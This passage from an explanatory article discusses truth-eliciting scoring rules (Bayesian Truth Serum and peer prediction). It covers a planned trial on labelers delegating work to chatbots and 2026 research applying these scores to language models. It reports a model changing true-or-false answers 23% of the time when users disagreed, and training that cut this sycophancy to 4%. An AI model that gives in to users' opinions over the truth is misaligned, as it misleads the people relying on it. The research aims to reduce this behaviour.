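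A trial of delegation would need four groups of labelers, all doing the same comparisons. Two groups would receive flat pay, one with the assurance and one without, and two would receive real scores, again with and without the assurance. Researchers could estimate how many labelers delegate by planting questions that popular chatbots get wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who delegate, they would need about 290 people in each group, even if the questions identified every delegate correctly. The total would be about 1,160 people, compared with almost 2,000 in the Halloween game.

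### The same rules applied to models

In 2026 researchers used both ideas to train language models. Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded a model with BTS scores to reduce *sycophancy*, the habit of giving in to a user's stated opinion. Before training, the model changed its answers to true-or-false questions 23% of the time when a user disagreed. Training cut this to 4% and raised accuracy when users disagreed from 80% to 93%, without giving the model any correct answers to learn from. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness that an eight-billion-parameter model had lost in deliberately harmful training, using scores calculated by a model about one-sixtieth its size.

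These results show that the scores can carry useful information about honesty, but not that people would respond to them. Training adjusts a model directly towards whatever scores well, but a labeler has to understand the rule, trust the requester and want the money, and may still decide that the extra pay isn't worth the extra reading.

Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the models also share the starting beliefs that BTS requires, because all the answers come from one model with one prompt. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs in public datasets are often very different.

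Results with people don't predict results with models either. Robust BTS improved the reports that the business owners in Amravati gave about their neighbors. But when Mytsyk and colleagues tried both methods on models, the original BTS reduced sycophancy and Robust BTS did not.
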